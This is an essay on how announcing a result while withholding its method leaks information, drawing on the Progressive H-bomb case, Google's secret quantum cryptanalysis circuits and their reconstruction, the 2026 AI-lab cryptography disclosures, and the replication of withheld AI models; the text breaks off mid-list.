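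The designers were confident that their fission bomb would work without a test. They were far less confident about a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion. They wrote that they could see "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing", but added that they had once felt much the same about fission and that further study might change their minds.

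### Howard Morland and the hydrogen bomb

Twelve years later the journalist Howard Morland set out to describe the hydrogen bomb from public sources. He was a former Air Force pilot with an economics degree and a handful of undergraduate science courses. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, had commissioned him to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. He and his editors thought that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about these weapons, and that showing how little of it was justified would help bring them in.

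Morland, who had no security clearance, worked on the article for about six months. The Kirkus review of his later book about the case lists his sources as encyclopedia articles, college physics textbooks, technical papers, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons plants. The article explained in general terms how the bomb worked. Morland later complained that people who had never read it thought he had published instructions for building a bomb in a garage, something he said was impossible to do.

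In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to have its facts checked. The department replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite the article. The editors refused, and the government sued. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction that stopped publication. He believed it was the first of its kind in American history (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

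### Why public facts might be dangerous together

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government replied that some of it was not public, and that the rest was dangerous because nobody had set out these concepts together before.

Warren largely agreed with the government. The article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources. He also explained why an article made of public facts could still help someone. Its author had to know which facts mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Published sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. Warren wrote that the article could be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", because a reader would not have to try the other designs.

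He gave a historical example of how long an expert can spend on a wrong approach. In the late 1930s, a team of French physicists working on the chain reaction left an essential step out of their equation. The step looks elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists to build the weapon. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get the weapon sooner, and that a delay of even a few years could matter. He also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. That argument is based on the size of the possible harm and provides little evidence of how likely the article was to cause it.

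### Would a competent team have found it anyway?

Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder, two physicists with inside knowledge, argued about this in private letters during the case. Bethe, a Nobel laureate, had given evidence for the government. Kidder designed weapons at Livermore and supported the magazine. Morland (2002) published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified them.

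Kidder asked Bethe to imagine how a foreign government would look for the secret. He argued that only a country that could already build a fission bomb was worth considering, and that such a country would have good physicists. It would form a study group of them to search the relevant literature systematically. Kidder thought there was no chance that they would miss the important articles or fail to deduce the secret after laying them side by side. He added that the U.S. government could not call the secret vital and also assume that other countries would look for it in "a haphazard and amateurish manner".

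Bethe had written in an earlier letter that West Germany and Japan might well find the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but had decided not to build nuclear weapons. He worried more about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but perhaps "not quite good enough to get the main idea on their own". Morland's article would give it to them. In his reply to Kidder, Bethe agreed that some governments would probably set up a competent study group. But he feared that a country with no plans to build nuclear weapons might change its mind if it learned that a hydrogen bomb was within its reach.

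Bethe supported his view with the case of France, whose nuclear scientists were competent and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that they had needed ten years after their first fission test. The gap was actually eight years, from 1960 to 1968, which is still long. Kidder answered that the delay might have had other causes, and that the French had not had the articles published in the 1970s. Bethe's view had some other support. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. However, the students' failure does not show that a state laboratory would fail, and neither physicist could cite a test like the one at Livermore.

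Bethe may have conceded less in their last exchange than Kidder believed. Bethe wrote in a short final note that he still disagreed about the French but that Kidder was right about two of the published articles. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret was already out. But in his preceding letter, Kidder had argued only that those articles revealed more than Bethe had thought. Bethe could accept that and still doubt that a weaker team would find the articles and combine them correctly.

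### How the case collapsed

The government weakened its own case. To persuade the court that the article was dangerous, its witnesses had to swear that much of it was accurate, and some did so in public. Before that, a foreign reader could not have known whether Morland had guessed correctly. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had confirmed something nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. Kidder made a similar complaint and pointed out that the whole world now knew a man with an economics degree had found the secret.

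Then a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a government library in Los Alamos. Congress's auditors reported in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (GAO, 1979) that officials had taken short cuts while declassifying nearly 1.5 million documents, and that some reviewers did not understand what they were reading. One very sensitive document had been available to the public from July 1975 to May 1979, and nobody had recorded who read or copied it. Warren refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that declassifying the documents by mistake did not put them in the public domain.

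Chuck Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing what he had worked out, including a design of his own. He had not seen Morland's article. After a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September 1979, the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* as pointless. The magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether a government may suppress a compilation of public facts.

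Hansen was the second amateur to reach a similar answer, but it is hard to know how independently he worked, so his letter may support Kidder less strongly than it appears to. Government lawyers suspected that scientists with clearances had leaked information. A newspaper report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes a more innocent explanation, that any mistakes Hansen and Morland shared came from using the same public materials. Hansen also wrote after the government had confirmed that a design like this was broadly right.

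Morland's own work is weak evidence for the same reason. He interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants, and Bethe observed that the government would not have given such access to a citizen of South Africa or Argentina. At Livermore, the committee had communicated in writing because a knowledgeable person can confirm a guess with a look. Morland spent months talking to such people, so his success does not show that someone could have done the same working only from a library abroad.

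He also made mistakes. A month after the article appeared, he published corrections, drawing on Hansen's letter and one of the Los Alamos reports. Kidder had already told Bethe that the article's picture of the bomb was more likely to mislead a designer than to help one. It remains disputed whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and there is no public evidence that the article helped one try. That lack of evidence is equally consistent with Kidder's view that the information was already available and Warren's remark that a country would first need the industry to use it.

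In 2015 the Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb, but did not try to block its publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) reports that the book reached number one in Amazon's physics, nuclear physics and military technology categories after the *New York Times* covered the dispute.

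## What does announcing a result give away when the method is withheld?

The Livermore physicists knew from the start that a fission bomb was possible. Announcing any result, even without the method, gives rivals the same kind of help. Knowing that a solution exists is valuable because researchers spend much of their time on problems that turn out to have none.

### When a search is worth starting

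A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team is deciding whether to spend the next month looking for a solution. Its decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that a solution exists;
- h, the chance of finding it in a month, if it exists;
- V, the value of having it;
- c, the cost of a month's search.

The search pays if p × h × V is greater than c.

Suppose a solution is worth V = 100, a month of searching costs c = 2, and a month's search has an h = 5% chance of finding a solution if one exists. A team that thinks the probability p that a solution exists is 0.2 expects to gain 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1 from a month that costs 2, so it works on something else. If somebody credible then announces a solution, p rises to 1 and the expected gain to 5, so the team starts searching, although it has learned nothing about the method. The search breaks even when p is c ÷ (h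 × V), which here is 0.4.

An announcement also stops people from giving up. Without one, each fruitless month is some evidence that there is nothing to find. A team that starts with a 0.5 probability that a solution exists will begin the search, but after eight months of failure its estimate drops just below 0.4 and it quits. Even if the solution exists, the team would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it in that time. A team that knows it exists will keep going and will need 20 months on average to find it.

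More teams may also join the search. If 20 teams search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in any given month is 64%.

These numbers are invented, and in real research h changes as people learn. But the model does show that announcing that a result exists gives away the most when experts had doubted it was possible. If they had already put p at 0.9, they were probably searching anyway.

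Most announcements also include clues beyond the fact that the result exists, and these raise h. A performance figure may let readers rule out methods that could never reach it, and the authors' names lead them to earlier work by the same people.

### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced a result about elliptic-curve cryptography but withheld the method. This cryptography protects web traffic, messages and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key and a public key calculated from it. An ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

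The machine's required size depends on the circuit, the quantum equivalent of a program. Each circuit needs a certain number of qubits, which are units of quantum memory, and of Toffoli gates, which are slow operations that account for most of the running time.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits that greatly reduced these computing requirements. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. A logical qubit is spread over many physical qubits to protect it from errors. The team estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits would be enough, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. A machine that had done half the calculation in advance could then find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes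 on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept one before it is recorded.

The team published these figures but withheld the circuits. It had published full details when it showed that breaking RSA, another widely used system, would take fewer resources than previously estimated, but it now thought that a detailed design might help criminals or hostile states. Saying nothing also seemed dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their cryptography, which takes a long time.

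Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, added that an unsupported estimate could itself do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence and anyone can cause alarm with a made-up number. The team therefore wanted to convince people that its figures were right without showing them the circuits. It compared this approach to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, and argued that withholding the details was justified because the weakness was so hard to fix.

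Gidney (2026), a member of the team, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the main improvement in 2025 and meant to publish it as usual, but met with objections. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a quantum computer able to break this cryptography would exist within years. If it did, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their systems in time. The team published the figures with a proof as a compromise.

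### A proof that hides what it is about

The team used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without showing them the evidence. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a toy example. Someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers, then publishes the answer, 5, along with a proof that the program produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

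Google's secret input was a circuit. The program ran it on about nine thousand random test cases, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. It generated the test cases from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. The circuit carried out only one step of the attack, but a full attack mostly repeats that step, so the circuit's size was enough to support the team's total for the full attack.

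Babbush and colleagues admitted that describing the proof revealed two features of the attack. Its circuit does ordinary arithmetic, arranged so that a quantum computer can apply it to many values at once, and the attack uses windowed arithmetic, which handles a long number in blocks instead of one digit at a time. They thought neither would surprise a specialist, since all earlier work on the problem had the first feature and recent designs commonly had the second.

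In April, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's. It certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although a circuit without them could not do the calculation. Ryan had found mistakes in Google's checking program that let him hide about six million gates from the count and break a rule that real quantum circuits must obey. Google's software accepted his proof, which looked no different from a genuine one.

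Google corrected the program, and its own figures were unaffected. But for more than two weeks, anyone relying on the proof had been relying on software that would also have certified a false result. If Google had published the circuit, specialists could have counted the gates themselves. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of experts in the subject. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions, and the withheld circuit received no such useful criticism.

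### How an outsider matched the circuits

Google's design stayed out of public view for two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) described an equivalent circuit in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* and released the code. His circuit needed 1,192 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, and used about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, did not dispute Google's reasons for secrecy. He wrote only that he was following earlier work in making his results reproducible.

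He reached this result partly by reading Google's own papers. Multiplication uses the most resources of any operation in the hidden circuit, and in late 2025 the team had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". Circuits for different purposes use the same basic parts, so keeping an improvement to one circuit secret is difficult without also withholding improvements to others.

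The announcement also helped in ways missing from the team's list of two leaked facts. It named the team, so readers knew whose earlier papers to search. It also showed which approach was worth pursuing. Schrottenloher had helped develop a rival approach that needs slightly fewer qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Google's paper made clear that its circuits used the standard approach, and its figures showed how much that approach could still be improved. Judge Warren had a similar fear about Morland's article, that it would spare a reader the blind alleys.

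Specialists could also reason backwards from the figures. In April, Ryan compared Google's qubit count with the published designs and identified the bottleneck, a large overhead that a circuit of a familiar type would have had to avoid. He had not found out how Google avoided it.

It is hard to say how much the announcement sped this up. Google's multiplication technique had been public for months without anyone publishing a comparable circuit, and then one appeared 63 days after the announcement, according to Ivezic (2026), *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. That fits the search model, but Schrottenloher was already one of the leading people in the field and might have got there anyway. His success is also poor evidence that a less skilled reader could have done the same. Less skilled readers no longer needed to once he had published, though, because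 one able person who publishes is enough to give a design to the whole middle group.

Google announced its result on 31 March, and Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on 1 June as the first to match it. Two months is therefore a better estimate of how long the algorithm stayed secret than the "only a few days" Bischoff gave in *Scientific American*, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. Strictly, it is the time until somebody published a match, since anyone who found one earlier could have kept quiet. The proof did fail within weeks, but Ryan's forgery revealed nothing about Google's circuit, and he wrote at the time that he did not know its details.

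### Gidney's case against hiding results

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, even without the clues in his team's papers. He gives three reasons why hiding research behind this kind of proof is likely to fail.

1. **It attracts attention.** Telling people that you have a solution and won't share it makes them curious. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks that wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
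2. **Knowing that a solution exists can be enough.** As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Gidney adds that the hard part is often just knowing which problem to work on.
3. **It shows whom to threaten.** A proof does not reveal the secret, but it does reveal who has it. Gidney thinks that if capable quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to make attacks much cheaper.

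In the search model, publicity increases the number of searchers and proof of existence raises p. Publicity probably mattered more in this case. Researchers had spent a decade reducing the resources that quantum attacks need, so most of them probably already believed further reductions were possible. They had less reason to expect such a large reduction on this particular problem, or to drop other work and look for it.

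Anyone known to hold a valuable secret faces a danger of threats, regardless of how easily others can rediscover the method. The danger would be most serious for a secret that was otherwise well kept.

Gidney concluded that publishing the figures while withholding the circuits had negligible benefits, and wrote, "We should just publish openly." His colleagues Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to copy the approach. They were right that defenders needed the figures, but publishing the full circuits would have given defenders the same warning with better evidence. The secrecy only kept the design from potential attackers for two months, when none of them had a machine that could run it.

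### An open contest with AI agents

Google's paper also led directly to a contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred participants, working with ordinary AI agents, competed to design the best circuit for the same step of the attack. An automatic checker tested every submission. Improvements went into a public repository for other contestants to build on, along with records of failed attempts.

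The organisers scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. The starting design scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July 2026 the contestants had lowered this to 1.496 billion, just under half the 2.993 billion for Google's circuit. They later reduced it to 1.259 billion.

| Circuit | Made public | Qubits | Toffoli gates, in millions | Design open? |
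|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March 2026 | 1,175 | 2.7 | No |
| Google, fewest gates | March 2026 | 1,425 | 2.1 | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June 2026 | 1,192 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June 2026 | 1,446 | 1.9 | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score by 26 July | July 2026 | 1,151 | 1.3 | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for a full attack | 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 | Yes |

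The headline score overstates the contestants' achievement, because the contest task was slightly easier than a real attack. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning circuit to the harder task. After allowing for occasional errors, the adapted circuit scored about 1.96 billion, roughly a third below Google's score. They warn against treating this as a strict win, because the teams counted some resources differently.

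The contest is better evidence about improving a design than about reconstructing a hidden one. Contestants had Google's figures to aim at and could use the techniques in its earlier papers, as well as Schrottenloher's open design. The contest was also not entirely separate from the people who held the secret, because Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is an author of both Google's paper and the contest's.

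Even so, the contest suggests that AI agents may reduce what an existence disclosure gives away, because they make searching cheaper. If c, the cost of a month's search, falls from 2 to 0.5, the break-even value of p falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the sceptical team that stayed away at p = 0.2 now starts work without an announcement. The more people are already searching on a slim hope, the less an announcement gives away. A discovery also becomes harder to keep to oneself, whether or not anyone announces it.

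### Cheap checks and a missing machine

Google's secret was unusually easy to break because checking a guess took so little effort. An ordinary computer could test a circuit of this type by running it on thousands of inputs and counting the gates, so people and AI agents could try an idea and see whether it helped. A team designing a bomb would have to build an experiment to test each idea. A secret about a physical device or a living organism may therefore last much longer after an announcement, even if just as many people try to uncover it.

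Losing this secret was also unusually harmless, because the circuits need over a thousand logical qubits and Bischoff puts the record in July 2026 at just under a hundred. A specialist who reconstructed the design therefore had little reason to keep it private and could expect credit for publishing it. Someone who reconstructed a weapon that was already usable might say nothing. Outsiders can count only public reconstructions, so finding none in a more dangerous field would not prove that a secret had been kept.

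### Silence as a clue

Keeping the result secret along with the method does not always help, because other people may notice the silence. From 1940, for example, American physicists held back papers on nuclear fission so that Germany would not benefit from them. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found almost nothing on the subject, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

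Flyorov could draw this conclusion because many papers on fission had appeared only two years earlier. If few had ever been published, he could have inferred nothing from their absence. It is less clear how much his letter changed, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, which gave the government better evidence than missing articles.

Drake expects people to read similar evidence in quantum research. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, in the newsletter realmscape, quotes his advice to assume from now on that researchers will keep the best algorithms to themselves. He added that "a blackout in academic publications would be a tell-tale sign."

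In November 2026 the mathematician Cook applied this reasoning to AI companies. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) noted that AI systems had recently helped to prove theorems in many areas of mathematics, but not in cryptography. Some people suspected that the companies had results too dangerous to publish. Cook thought the gap was some evidence for this, but he also offered an innocent explanation. Breaking a cipher takes a new idea, whereas many of the celebrated proofs had only confirmed what mathematicians already believed. A week later two companies announced that they had been withholding such results. The suspicion was right this time, but nobody has counted how often a gap in the literature meant only that nobody had found anything.

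### Clues that let people test a guess

Some disclosures let outsiders check whether they have guessed correctly. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. He worked in secret with the main software makers, who released a fix together on 8 July. He told the public that the flaw was serious, but asked other researchers not to speculate about it until he gave a talk in August, to give people time to install the fix.

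The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher who had not been told the details, published a guess that was largely right. A security company that knew the details then mistakenly posted an explanation that confirmed his guess, and working attack programs followed within days. Dullien knew which system had the flaw and that it was serious, and he could see what the repair had changed, so h was very high for an expert. The 13 days of secrecy were still useful in a way that Google's two months were not, because a repair existed and administrators could use the time to install it.

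A smaller secret came out in a similar way in November 2026. Anthropic had told some cryptographers about an unpublished paper on lattice cryptography, a family of methods intended to withstand quantum computers. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about it. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Michael DeBono used two AI models to suggest plausible titles until one title produced the same hash.

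Hoskinson's hash worked as designed, but the title of a technical paper is predictable enough to guess, and the hash confirmed the right guess at once. Google had also published a hash of its circuit, but there are too many possible circuits for anyone to find the right one by guessing.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, had caused an uproar a few days earlier by telling blog readers who asked that he had heard of such a result. He wrote that he had refused to lie. An honest person can find it hard to hide that a secret exists, since declining to deny a rumour tends to confirm it. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper when the rumours began, given that the attack posed no imminent threat.

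### The statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far less than Google had. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithm, gave no performance figures, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

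The companies still narrowed the search considerably. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which ruled out programming mistakes in particular products. They also said the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematical principles. They urged everyone to switch to those standards, which replace public-key systems. Most public-key systems in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves, so an informed reader had few candidates left to consider.

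The companies could hardly have avoided this, because they wanted people to adopt the new standards, and people might have hesitated if the companies had not said they were safe. But every system they cleared made the remaining ones more suspect. Withholding the timing also makes sense, because a rival who knew how long the search had taken could estimate h.

On 2 December, US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Outsiders had already been collecting clues for weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Even after the announcement, it was hard to judge how serious the discoveries were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have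 Always Existed* (2026) recounts that three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, wrote separately of "a significant threat".

The statement did not settle whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic curves that protect Bitcoin, which was the question cryptocurrency investors cared about most. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

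Two days later the *New York Times* reported an answer from unnamed sources, summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). The sources described a serious attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that needed no quantum computer, though one said it seemed to affect only a weaker version. Anthropic reportedly found the attack in October, and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Neither company confirmed this, and the newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) adds that the researchers had told their models to look for weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

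If the report is accurate, the name of the affected system came out because people talked, not because someone deduced it. No outsider is known to have reconstructed the attack. But the leak makes a search easier, since a rival no longer has to divide its effort between RSA and elliptic curves. US officials are mainly worried that a state such as China could use enormous computing power to find the same weakness, then read encrypted data it has stolen over roughly the past 15 years. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that criminals were not a current concern and that such attacks would remain "the domain of national security".

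OpenAI's replication suggests how quickly a well-equipped rival might succeed. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's researchers had heard that there was something to find. If they had, a company with comparable models needed about a month to find the weaknesses after their existence was disclosed privately. Otherwise, two companies found them independently at nearly the same time, and others with similar models may well do so too.

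In their statement, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports care in disclosing a discovery when it threatens systems in use and people need time to assess and repair them. But she thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies. In her view, decades of open attempts to break cryptography have made it strong. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

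Her argument gives the companies a good reason to look for weaknesses, since a defender who stops looking learns nothing while other people carry on. It gives them less reason to expect the results to stay secret, because an adversary who can make similar discoveries can probably make this one. At most, the companies can hope to delay that discovery until people have switched. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer, so the secret has to last at least several months against states that now know it exists. Google's secret lasted two months, but Google had published exact figures and its earlier papers contained the main idea.

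## How quickly have AI systems been rebuilt when their makers held something back?

AI companies often describe roughly how a system works but withhold the code, the training data or the weights. Outsiders then try to build an equivalent. They took two months to match Google's quantum circuits, and between four months and nearly two years to match the AI systems in the table below.

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 generate text, and its later model o1 works through a problem at length before answering. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs.

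| Original | Published at first | Withheld at first | Who matched it | Time taken | Computing cost | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, smallest model | Larger models, training data | Two master's students at Brown University (OpenGPT-2) | 6 months | About $50,000 | Similar on most texts |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | Weights, code, data | Meta (OPT-175B) | 23 months | About $6 million | Roughly equal |
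| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Contest results, short talk | Full paper, code, weights | University of Washington (RoseTTAFold) | Under 7 months | – | Close, but less accurate |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Detailed paper, limited website | Code, weights | Chai Discovery (Chai-1) | 4 months | – | About equal |
| | | | MIT (Boltz-1) | 6 months | – | About equal |
| | | | ByteDance (Protenix) | 8 months | – | About equal |
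| o1, September 2024 | Scores, general approach | Method, weights, most of the raw reasoning | DeepSeek (R1) | 4 months | About $300,000, plus $5.6 million for the base model | Better at maths, worse at science |

The times run from the first announcement to the day someone made a matching system public or, in Protenix's case, published a technical report. A dash means there is no reliable figure. The costs exclude wages.

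### GPT-2

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company released the rest over nine months to study the risks at each size. In August 2019 OpenAI noted that nobody else had yet publicly released a model as large as the biggest GPT-2, but students at Brown University did so later that month.

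Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the published code of Grover, a fake-news generator, and kept nearly all its settings. They reused the program that OpenAI's small models use to turn text into numbers, and adapted another open project's program for collecting web pages. Google donated the computing time.

The main gap in what OpenAI published about GPT-2's data was how it had cleaned the web pages, which Reddit users had recommended. The students had to guess, after several failed attempts to contact OpenAI's researchers. Samples that OpenAI released later showed that it had kept much shorter documents than the students did. Even so, the copy predicted most kinds of text about as well as the original, so the missing details had done little to prevent others from rebuilding the model.

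The students concluded that "an overwhelning number of interested parties" could also rebuild GPT-2, since neither of them had worked on language models before. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because they were computer scientists at a research university with two professors as co-authors, and most people cannot get $50,000 of computing for free. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found that people who talked about misusing GPT-2 seemed to understand little of the technology. Such people could not have rebuilt the model, but some might have managed to run a finished copy once the students released one.

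Nothing much seems to have come of it. When OpenAI released the largest model itself in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Vanya Cohen, one of the students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The other, Aaron Gokaslan, complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. But unlike most software flaws, fake text had no quick fix.

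The students were unusual mainly in publishing their copy. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The students also made the next such project easier by releasing their reconstructed training data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports a surge of interest in the data after chatbots became popular. Meanwhile, computing became much cheaper. Simon Willison's blog entry *28th May 2024* (2024) describes software that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

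### GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, and matching it took nearly four times as long as matching GPT-2. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier found that the biggest obstacle was computing power, followed by the shortage of engineers who knew how to train such large models. He found that missing data and ideas had not slowed people much.

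Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including early experiments, with a core team of 25 people. Two years later, Meta spent about $6 million on computing to build a similar model with a core team of 11. Much of the saving came from better chips, and free software for training large models had made the engineering easier. Cottier estimated that collecting GPT-3's training text cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of what a typical project spent on computing.

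Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought that with a budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because almost everything would have had to work the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough, because they could have afforded mistakes. The skill level S in the capable-implementer argument therefore depended on the budget.

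Within seven months of GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, though it had not tried to copy GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the computers, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they had been slower than OpenAI because they hadn't fully appreciated how useful these models were, or how predictably the models improved with size. They learned this from the GPT-3 paper, but most of its other readers couldn't afford to build what it described.

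Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Many of his figures are rough estimates like this. The ranking of obstacles is more reliable because the costs of computing and data differ so much.

### AlphaFold

The people who rebuilt AlphaFold had an advantage over those who rebuilt GPT-3 because they could train on the same public database DeepMind had used. Biologists had spent decades adding measured protein structures to it.

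AlphaFold 2 won a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. DeepMind outlined its method in a short talk. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, used some of the same ideas to build RoseTTAFold and described it publicly in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was much more accurate than earlier programs but not quite as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full paper and code in July, so nobody knows whether Baker's group would have matched AlphaFold 2 without them.

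This is good evidence that an outline can be enough for an expert team that was already close. It is weak evidence about anyone else, since few groups knew as much about predicting protein structures as Baker's.

The AlphaFold 3 paper, published in May 2024, described the method in great detail, but DeepMind withheld the code and limited how many predictions outsiders could make each day on its website. After many scientists protested, DeepMind released the code in November and offered the weights to academics who applied.

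Chai-1 had already come out in September. On a standard test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 appeared six days after DeepMind released its code, too soon for the code to have helped much. One of the MIT team's biggest problems was sorting out inconsistencies in the public database, practical work that even a detailed paper can't do for its readers. A well-funded start-up ran one of the three rebuilding teams, and the company that owns TikTok ran another.

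### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave test scores and said that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the "chain of thought" that o1 writes before answering. It also reported that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think, but it did not explain how the training worked. OpenAI published a few full examples of the model's reasoning but showed users only a summary, partly for "competitive advantage".

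The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple method for its first version, R1-Zero:

1. Start with an ordinary language model.
2. Give it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check.
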